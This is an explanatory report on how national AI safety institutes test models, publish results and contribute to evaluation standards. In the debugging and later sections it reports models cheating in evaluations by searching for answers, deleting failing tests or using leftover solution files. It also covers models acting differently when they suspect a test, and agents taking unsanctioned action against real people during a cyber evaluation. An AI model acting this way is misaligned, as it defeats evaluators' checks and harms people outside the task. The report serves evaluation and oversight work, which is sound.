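# How national AI safety institutes set evaluation standards, run public rankings and keep them neutral

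## What national AI safety institutes are and what they can do

A national AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI systems and develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom founded the first one in November 2023, and nine countries and the European Union now belong to an international network of such bodies. OpenAI head Sam Altman has called for a US-led forum to set standards, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has backed a US standards body, according to an August 2026 commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Whether the institutes could set such standards, or publish model rankings that rival developers and governments would accept as fair, depends first on their powers and resources.

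### Origins and powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the institute model to April 2023, when the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, the month of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the institute's founding document, the UK government wrote that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better. The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three institutes the first wave.

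All three institutes sat inside government, were staffed by researchers, and worked on the safety of the most advanced AI systems, not AI policy at large. None could compel a company to do anything. UK AISI hired Geoffrey Irving, known for his work on having AI systems debate each other as a safety method. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback.

Araujo and colleagues see the lack of regulatory powers as an advantage, because a body that issues no licences or fines can stay small, recruit from industry and avoid the procedures and political fights that come with regulation. State backing still gives an institute some leverage, since a company that refuses to work with it may face stricter rules later. This argument is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by comparing institutes that have regulatory powers with those that don't. The study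 also cites press reports that some developers had failed to cooperate with UK AISI's testing, though the institute denied them.

Access has widened since then. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test models before release, and has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. The US institute, now usually called CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do even where it would otherwise refuse. Institutes can therefore do substantial testing with developers' consent, but they can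 lose access if a developer withdraws it.

### The ten members, their money and their legal position

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) dates from November 2024. Its membership has not grown as fast as the number of national institutes. CEPA lists Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as having set up institutes since then. China is a less clear case, because Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that the Chinese AI Safety Network had few links to the government.

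Budget figures are incomplete, and many are old. The best recent account for the US is *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer. It puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By the same account, UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. That would be just under $90 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the "£100 million until 2030" that Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024. The older figure very probably understates current UK spending.

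Entries in the table come from the 2024 study unless they show a later date. The study covered seven of the ten members. Dashes appear for Australia, Kenya and South Korea because the Network's announcements list them but don't give a ministry, budget or legal basis for the bodies that represent them.

| Member | Body | Parent | Power to compel developers | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
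| Australia | — | — | — | — |
| Canada | AI safety institute | — | None (2024) | C$50 million |
| EU | AI Office | European Commission | Yes, under the AI Act | €46.5 million for set-up |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | — | None (2024) | — |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | None (2024) | — |
| Kenya | — | — | — | — |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | — | None (2024) | $37 million for set-up (2022) |
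| South Korea | — | — | — | — |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | None (2026) | £100 million until 2030 (2024 figure); over 100 technical staff, by the AI Security Institute's own count |
| US | CAISI | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None (2026) | About $15 million in 2026 (Transformer) |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private auditors that frontier developers would have to hire. Transformer notes that a developer could still ignore its auditor's recommendations. When Transformer wrote, nobody had introduced the larger bill, and it looked unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

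### A test result, guidance, a standard and a rule

News reports tend to run together four things that an institute might produce or contribute to. They differ in who has to take notice.

A test result applies only to one model under stated conditions. CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before the release. UK AISI had no power to require those fixes.

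Guidance is advice on how to obtain such findings. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI.) The Network's list of agreed testing practices, published in February 2026, is also guidance, and testers may choose whether to follow it.

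A formal standard comes from a recognised standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), after a consultation that is usually slow because it has to be open and inclusive. Araujo and colleagues distinguish developing a standard, which means finding good practice and writing it down, from setting one, which means making the text official. Most institutes only develop standards. In Britain in 2024, a separate AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, was responsible for setting them. CAISI is instructed to help industry develop *voluntary* standards.

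The EU AI Office differs from the other institutes because it helps to enforce binding rules, which carry a legal penalty or burden. The AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure their systems. The Office also oversees a code of practice that companies may sign. According to Araujo and colleagues, a company that follows the code is presumed to comply with the Act, while one that does not must prove its compliance in some other, more burdensome way. An evaluation method that would only be a recommendation in the UK can therefore become part of a company's legal defence in the EU.

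The US government also makes binding decisions about models, but CAISI does not make them. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI is part of that department and seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But Transformer found that a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members decided the outcome, and that the evaluations had little influence on it. Araujo and colleagues had described evaluations as useful because passing or failing one should lead to an action defined in advance, but nobody had defined such an action in this case.

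### What the changes of name changed

The UK institute, the US institute and the Network have all changed their names since the start of 2025, the US institute twice. Their remits changed less than the new wording suggests.

The UK was the first to rename its institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that "Security" would replace "Safety" in the name. Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* lists the risks he put at the centre: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government said the institute would not cover bias or freedom of speech. The founding document of 2023 had already put both safety and security in scope, and some of the institute's work since the change would have fitted the old name equally well. The Star's *Inside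 the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a visit in May 2026 during which a reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for anthrax.

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May that the US institute's new name would keep the word "safety" and that a draft press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. The following month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. In a statement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, his department complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security".

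In 2024 the U.S. institute's three stated goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices and support coordination around it. CAISI kept the institute's testing, guidance and voluntary agreements with developers, but the U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and ensure US dominance of international AI standards. A body that measures American and Chinese models while promoting American dominance will find it harder to show that it is neutral, however good its tests are.

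The Network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members would focus on the science of measurement, with the UK as coordinator. Members can agree on how to test a model but still have different aims for the testing. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and lists CAISI's purposes there as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

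NIST's consortium of outside organisations also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, becoming the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now work on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

In the most recent change, President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence to the new term. "SI" in US documents therefore covers any AI system, whereas researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses human beings. The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new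 statutory definition, so the meaning may change.

CAISI's own name changed with it. The name on the institute's home page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The task list on that page is nearly word for word the June 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI". Almost the only visible difference is that the earlier text named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as CAISI's partner on voluntary standards, while the new one refers to "NIST staff". SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reproduced part of the earlier text. The abbreviation CAISI therefore still refers to the same body doing the same work.

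### Benchmarks, leaderboards and what can go wrong with them

Suppose an institute wants to know how well AI models repair faulty software. It collects 200 faulty programs, writes an automatic check for each that passes only when the fault is gone, and counts the passes. This fixed set of tasks and its scoring rule form a benchmark. Model A repairs 120 programs and scores 60%. If the institute publishes that score in a table ranking A against other named models, and updates the table as new models appear, it is running a leaderboard.

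The 60% may be misleading. If A's training data included 40 of the 200 programs along with their solutions, A could repair those 40 from memory and half of the other 160, for a total of 120. Its success rate on programs outside its training data would then be 50%. This problem is called contamination, and it can favour whichever developer gathered the most text from the web.

The score also depends on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. If A can run each program, read the error message and try again, it might repair 150, or 75%. Both scores are correct, since 60% describes A working unaided and 75% describes it with a particular set of tools. Adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the best a model can do is called elicitation. The members of the Network accept that an evaluator may aim at either best-case performance or performance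 in expected use, depending on the purpose, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They also agree that whole systems need testing as well as bare models, but they have not settled how to do it.

If each of the 200 programs is 20 lines long and contains a single fault, a high score may be weak evidence that an AI system can maintain a bank's software. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure, and careful scoring cannot provide it if the tasks don't test that ability.

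An index combines several benchmarks into a single score, which adds one more choice about how much weight to give each benchmark. Suppose model A scores 60 on software repair and 80 on mathematics, and model B scores 70 and 66. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 68. If repair counts three times as much as mathematics, B leads by 69 to 65. Neither set of weights is plainly unfair, but the choice between them determines which model ranks first.

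None of the ten institutes appears to run a standing public leaderboard, as there is none in CAISI's task list or the Network's announcements. UK AISI publishes evaluations of individual models. CAISI has also published some, including one of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 for anyone to download. However, Transformer reports that the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments that month. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that a presidential order of June 2026 calls for a secret benchmark, which the National Security Agency will use to decide which new models count as frontier models under a voluntary scheme for developers.

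## Writing guidance on how to test a model

In 2026 the institutes began to publish step-by-step advice on testing AI models, much of it meant to prevent errors like those in the software-repair example. Most of the advice is in two documents. CAISI released the first, a draft called NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on it until 31 March. The second, *Best Practice*, came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July, when its members met in Seoul. Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of another language model.

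The Network's July document builds on AI 800-2 and refers readers to it for detail at most steps. In February the Network's members had published eight points of agreement, which the AI Security Institute summarised. Most are hard to dispute, such as deciding the purpose before testing, checking the quality of results even on a small budget, describing each evaluation separately, and writing the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. NIST wrote that this consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The ten members therefore partly agreed to build on an American draft, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if ten institutes had reached the same advice separately.

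AI 800-2 has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It applies to AI agents (systems that use tools and take many steps on their own) as well as to bare models. The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators (testers who are neither the developer nor the customer) and assumed they would use existing tests. Its guidance gives more practical detail on elicitation than AI 800-2 does, but leaves out the interpretation of results.

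The Network also leaves out agent tests, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a model's safeguards), tests of how a model tends to behave, assessments that need specialist judgement, and uplift studies. These are large omissions. For example, red-teaming looks for the kind of vulnerabilities that UK AISI found in GPT-5 before its release.

### From purpose to protocol

An evaluator following either document first writes down why it is testing, for example to compare models before a purchase or to judge whether a model could help with cyber-attacks. It then defines the construct, which is the ability it wants to measure. The definition should be specific enough to test, such as "repairs single faults in short programs without help" rather than "good at programming", and it limits what the evaluator may claim afterwards. If an ability has parts, such as finding a fault and writing the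 repair, the evaluator should measure them separately or make sure that weakness in one doesn't hide strength in the other.

The next step is to survey existing benchmarks, many of which are ready to run in software such as Inspect and Moonshot. The Network advises evaluators to write down what each benchmark is supposed to measure and, where possible, to read its questions. A benchmark may measure the ability directly, measure something related to it, or predict an outcome the evaluator cares about. A direct measure needs to cover the relevant range of tasks, while a related measure needs separate evidence, for instance from subject experts, that the relation holds.

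A benchmark also needs to be hard enough to separate the leading models. If they all score close to 100%, it is saturated. A low score is hard to interpret without a comparison, since 10% would be impressive on questions where human experts score 5%.

CAISI advises that automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less well for subjective tasks or those that involve a person (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The Network adds that choosing to automate a test can distort it, because evaluators drift towards whatever a machine can score. It wants evaluators to choose automation deliberately and to compare the automatic grades with human grades on a representative sample.

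The evaluator then fixes the protocol, which is the procedures for selecting questions, writing prompts, querying the model and scoring its answers. The Network takes three principles for these choices from AI 800-2: comparability between models, external validity (whether the result holds outside the test) and control of cost. The EU's code of practice also calls for evaluators to show external validity. The three principles often conflict. For example, a long, realistic conversation with a customer-service model costs more than a single question and is harder to keep the same for every model.

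### Identical grading, flexible prompts

Comparability is the hardest of the three to apply, and the Network handles it by separating the grading of answers from their production. Evaluators should always grade every model's answers with the same criteria and the same graders, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the grading. Prompts and settings may differ between models if the evaluator wants to find the most each model can do, since a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do with a better one. They should stay the same if the evaluator wants to know how models respond to one particular prompt.

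An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. An institute expands its collection of faulty programs to 1,000 and sets aside 250 for final scoring. It wants to compare models C and D. It uses a standard prompt to ask each model to find the fault and return only the changed lines. An automatic check then inserts those lines and runs the program.

Staff try both models on the other 750 programs and notice that D often corrects the fault but returns the whole program, which the check can't read. They write a prompt for D that includes an example of the required format, and they raise its reasoning effort, the amount of computation it uses before answering. They put the same work into C and find a slightly better prompt for it. Then they run both versions of the test on the 250 programs they had set aside.

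| Model | Shared prompt | Tuned prompts |
|---|---|---|
| C | 155 of 250 (62%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |
| D | 130 of 250 (52%) | 190 of 250 (76%) |

C leads by 10 points with the shared prompt, and D leads by 12 with tuned prompts. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large with 250 programs. The check was the same throughout, so both rankings are correct. A company that plans to send one standard instruction to whichever model it uses should look at the shared-prompt column, while an institute worried about the most criminals could get out of a model should look at the tuned-prompt column.

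If staff had instead kept the shared prompt and changed the check to accept whole programs from D alone, D's score would have risen. But the strict rule might have rejected some of C's repairs too, so the comparison would have been invalid. If they relaxed the rule, they had to relax it for both models.

Tuning can also be unfair. If staff had spent a week tuning D and an afternoon tuning C, part of D's lead would have come from the extra tuning. The Network asks evaluators to record every change they try, the reason for it and its effect, so that outsiders can judge whether each model had a fair test. It doesn't ask for equal time or an equal number of attempts per model. Such a rule may not matter much when an institute studies a single model, but an institute that ranks rival developers' models would probably need one.

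### Tuning, running and debugging

Evaluators who tune prompts and score a model on the same questions can overstate its ability. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions, and each prompt has a true success rate of 60%. If luck affected each prompt independently, the best would score about 69%, nine points too high. The Network counts this mistake among the most common and serious in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three separate sets: two to five questions to explore by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the last set until tuning is over.

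This division makes the final score less precise, which the Network doesn't state explicitly. If the institute had only its original 200 programs, about 50 would be left for the final score. A score of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way on 200 programs, and nearly 14 on 50. The Network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for tuning. But an evaluator with a small benchmark has no good way to divide it, and needs more questions.

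Before running the test, the evaluator records the settings that could change the result. These include the exact version of the model, whether its safeguards are on, and which company is hosting it, because hosts can run the same model at lower numerical precision or with a shorter limit on text. The evaluator should also put each question to the model several times, because answers vary even when the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. The evaluator runs a small trial before the full test and keeps complete logs of the model's work and of any grading done by a language model.

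Testers debug throughout the run, mostly by reading those logs. A model may have misread the instructions, or the grader may have marked a refusal as a wrong answer. The model may also have cheated by searching for the answers online, deleting a test it was failing, or using a solution file left in the test environment. Smith reports that CAISI treats internet access as an especially important decision because of the risk of cheating. The Network advises switching it off unless the task needs it.

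A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. Evaluators should report any sign in the model's written reasoning that it suspects a test. The absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model was unaware, and researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure awareness that a model doesn't express.

The Network suggests checking whether a host has served a faulty version of a model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is sensible, but evaluators need to investigate scores that are much higher than the developer's as well as those that are much lower. If they look for errors only when their score is lower, they will tend to correct the mistakes that hurt the model and leave the ones that help it, and their results will move towards the developer's figures.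 Preregistration, settling the experiments and a draft of the report before testing starts, gives some protection, and the Network calls it best practice in its glossary.

### What to publish and what to keep back

The Network's members agreed in February that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but left open how much information evaluators should share. The Canadian institute took up that question in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the country's ministry for innovation and industry. The institute's starting position is maximum transparency. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the model's version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer.

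The paper illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying success rates that fits this result reasonably well, is 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87, its interval by the same method is about 79% to 92%, so there is little reason to think it is the better model. If both models kept those success rates, the benchmark would need about 600 questions before chance became an unlikely explanation for the four-point gap, assuming for simplicity that the two results are independent. NIST covers more precise statistical models in a separate document, AI 800-3.

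A more detailed reporting standard comes from outside the institutes. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It covers the threat a test addresses, how the test was built and graded, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results.

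STREAM's questions on interpretation go further than the Canadian minimum. The report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether the testers had preregistered those conditions. It should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before the model's release, and whether they disagreed about them. The answers would show a reader whether a company tested its model under pressure or reached its conclusion before testing. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a thorough account of a bad test could still score well.

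McCaslin and colleagues give an example of why such detail matters. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, with the questions changed from multiple choice to open-ended. This made the test harder and more realistic, but nobody could properly compare the score with earlier results without knowing exactly what OpenAI had changed.

ISED Canada says evaluators should withhold three things: datasets containing dangerous information, such as instructions for weapons; the methods testers used to get past a model's safeguards; and part of any test set, so that developers can't train on it. Developers can use published questions to generate many similar ones for training, so the paper concludes that only withholding a large proportion of the test would reduce contamination substantially. Evaluators still disagree on how much to withhold.

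An evaluator may share with others information that it withholds from the public. The Canadian paper distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and other institutes, and the developer, who may need full details of a weakness to fix it. For a dangerous dataset, the public version of a report can describe how the evaluator built and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless examples.

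McCaslin and colleagues also describe how a developer can make withheld details more credible. The developer shares them with an independent third party, such as an AI safety institute, and publishes that party's statement in its own report. Readers can't see the evidence the institute is vouching for, so the value of the statement depends on the institute's independence and its freedom to publish.

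### Small budgets and whole systems

Few evaluators can do everything in these documents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French institute, INESIA, for those with limited time, money, access or expertise. They should first identify the decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change what happens next. They should then start with light tests and test in more depth only where those show a signal.

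This helps an evaluator drop tests that nobody will act on, but a light test with little elicitation can miss an ability that a thorough one would find, so a negative result from the first round deserves less weight than a positive one. INESIA also asks evaluators to state such limits in their reports. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money in another way. The institute says it continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are already precise or stable. Neither approach settles which steps of the recommended procedure an evaluator with little money may skip, a question the Network leaves open in its July document.

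The Singaporean institute's advice is about testing whole systems. A bank's chatbot, for example, includes a model, the bank's instructions, a search tool for customer records and perhaps a filter on its answers. Testing the model alone would miss a fault in the search tool. As AISI summarises the paper, evaluators should identify the risks of the particular system, build a realistic environment and a representative set of test cases, and use a combination of fixed rules, language models and people for grading. They should measure both the result and how the system reached it. For example, a chatbot might pay the correct refund but break the bank's rules by opening another customer's file first.

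Systems that act on their own also make testing more dangerous. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that CAISI and two US security agencies have since issued for such events. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and confirming that agents are contained before they resume work. The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next round of guidance.

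### What commenters objected to

CAISI said it did not plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, and NIST does not appear to have replied to them. Some commenters published their own letters.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft pays too much attention to accuracy and too little to reliability. Suppose one agent always completes the same 70 tasks out of 100, while another has a 70% chance of completing each task on any attempt. Both have an accuracy of 70%. If each agent attempted every task five times, the first would complete its 70 tasks every time, but the second would complete only about 17 tasks all five times. A business could give a person the 30 tasks that the first agent fails, but it couldn't predict where the second would fail.

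The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured whether agents behaved consistently, handled reworded instructions and technical faults, could predict when they were likely to fail, and avoided serious harm when they failed. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may differ. They also found that errors in answer keys distort some reliability measures more than they distort accuracy, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

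They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and reliability a separate design principle. By their account, AI 800-2 mainly treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network took the same approach in July, and it cites the Princeton research only as reading on agents, which are outside its scope. The objection is strong for anyone deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised, but weaker for an assessment of misuse, where one success in five attempts at designing a weapon would be alarming enough.

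In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups objected to the choice of what to measure. The Alliance had applied the draft to a real case by testing whether several language models steered home buyers by race when recommending houses. The groups concluded that a well-run evaluation can still miss the most important harms if its designers didn't look for them. They want tests in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check for disparate treatment (different answers to identical requests from people of different groups) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for a protected group).

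The Alliance's trial also supports some of the general advice. Manual checks found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The Alliance warned that a provider could withdraw the language model used as a grader, which would break the whole test.

AI 800-2 appears to let evaluators measure discrimination, and as a voluntary document it can't impose the requirements that the groups ask for. But examples in guidance influence what people test. When the Network discusses a hiring application, it asks whether the business would rather avoid missing strong candidates or filter out weak ones, but not whether the errors fall more heavily on one group of applicants. It also excludes tests of how models tend to behave, which leaves out much of what the Alliance was measuring.

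The Box Commons, a smaller organisation, asked in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) for advice on tests used for certification, because regulators and insurers increasingly rely on the results and may not have technical staff to interpret them.

### Uplift studies and the status of the drafts

When CAISI released AI 800-2, it said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. The draft on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, followed on 24 November 2026, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

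In a typical uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to work with an AI model or with ordinary tools such as internet search, then compare how well the groups perform. In an invented example, if 35 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory task with the model and 20 of 100 complete it without, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A benchmark can't measure this uplift, because a model may answer every written question about the task correctly while a beginner using it still fails to complete the task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the difficulties of these studies and possible solutions. Until the November draft, the Network could only refer evaluators to suggestions from RAND, an American research organisation.

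AI 800-2 still seems to be a draft. The Network's July document links to the initial public version, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final text or a new number since. The final version may have a different number from the one that the Network and the Canadian institute cite. In August, NIST (2026) was still using the old style for AI 200-2, a separate draft on evaluation. The SP 2400 numbers appeared after the September order that replaced "AI" with "SI" in official documents, and NIST lists another draft in that series, SP 2400-102, dated 9 November.

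## Getting guidance into formal standards, regulation and procurement

AI 800-2 would not be binding even in its final version. Voluntary guidance gains force when a regulator cites it in a rule, a government buyer puts it in a contract, or an accreditation body makes it a condition for approving a laboratory. International standards bodies cannot impose requirements on developers or evaluators, but they write standards that regulators and buyers can cite. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains that most standards stay voluntary until policymakers refer to them in regulation.

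### From an institute's advice to an international standard

An institute that wants every published benchmark score to include a margin of error can put that advice in its own guidance within months. To make it an international standard, the institute would probably go through SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The institute can't vote there because each country has a single member, usually its national standards body, so it must first persuade that body to propose the rule.

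If SC 42 accepts the proposal, experts from the member countries write a text, revise it and put it to a vote. Under ISO and IEC rules, a draft needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Fort counted 39 participating members in August 2024. She also notes that committees typically revise a standard only every five years, and that most ISO and IEC standards are behind a paywall. A small evaluator might therefore have to buy the standard to follow its rule about margins of error.

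The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC can write their own standard or adopt one from ISO and IEC. If the European Commission requested the standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Regulators then presume that a company following it meets the legal duties it covers.

### NIST's zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to speed up the early part of this process. Its staff write "zero drafts", thorough early versions of a standard, and plan to hand them to the private bodies that develop standards. NIST says the people it consulted repeatedly told it that AI standards were urgent and that writing them well required many kinds of experts who don't normally take part.

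NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most. It then publishes a concept paper or outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it through further rounds of comment, and submits the result as a proposal for a new standard. For the pilot, it proposed four topics and chose two: public documentation of models and datasets, and testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It did not choose the terminology of AI systems or technical measures, such as watermarks, against the risks of synthetic content.

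The documentation draft is further along. It lists the fields that a developer should or could fill in when describing a model or dataset to the public. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026), it came out in July 2026 as the pilot's first document, and NIST took comments until 16 September.

At the end of July 2026, NIST had published only an outline of the draft on testing, and it doesn't appear to have released a full draft since. The *Outline* (2025) was open for comment until September 2025. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards, reported in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides from 2026, that staff were turning the outlines into full text. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the AI 200-2 draft, is a separate document despite the similar name.

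Much of the outline defines terms. If a bank orders a model for repairing its software, the supplier *verifies* the model by checking it against the bank's written specification. The bank *validates* it by checking that it meets the bank's needs in practice, which requires knowledge of the bank that the supplier may not have. *Testing* means measuring something by a strict, repeatable procedure, such as counting repairs on 200 programs. NIST treats all three as forms of *evaluation*, along with methods such as user interviews.

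The proposed standard would also help organisations set objectives, turn them into requirements and choose suitable methods, but it would not prescribe the methods. NIST wrote that the field was developing too fast for a specific, technical standard, and moved its summary of current methods to an appendix.

Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, objected that AI evaluation "is not limited to TEVV" and also includes benchmarking, exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since NIST already counts benchmarking as a method of evaluation. But a standard's definitions can influence what evidence regulators later accept, so evaluators who study real-world impact have good reason to want that work named in the standard.

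When the draft is ready, it will go to INCITS/AI, the industry-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. The committee would have to propose it, and SC 42 would have to accept it. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence than any other contributor to a national delegation. In its first 16 months, the pilot sent SC 42 nothing on testing, and the slowest part of the process may still be ahead.

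### The consortium behind the drafts

NIST also collects input for the drafts through emailed comments, listening sessions and its AI Consortium. The consortium began in February 2024 with about 200 outside organisations and grew to more than 280. In May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium and divided its work among six task groups, according to ExecutiveGov. One works on the TEVV zero draft. The others cover a toolkit for assessing AI risks, gaps in the science of evaluation, flaws in language models that intelligence analysts might use, templates for documenting models and tests, and chemical and biological security.

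It's hard to tell what the consortium has achieved. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST told members that activities would "resume in earnest in August 2026", which suggests a long lull. By the autumn the consortium had become the NIST SI Consortium and had a Task Group 8, on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Executive Gov reports one contribution, comments by members of this group on the incident-response practices that CAISI and the two security agencies issued.

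NIST lists Amazon, Anthropic and Apple as members of its AI consortium, along with two groups that work on AI risk, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are also members, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. NIST admits technically capable applicants on a first-come, first-served basis. This rule is simple to administer, but it does nothing to balance the companies that sell AI against the people who use it or live with its effects.

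### Fort's three models

Fort proposed three ways for institutes to work on international standards. She rated each on responsiveness (how quickly it could produce and revise standards), legitimacy (how widely others would trust them) and technical expertise.

| Model | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
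| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) |

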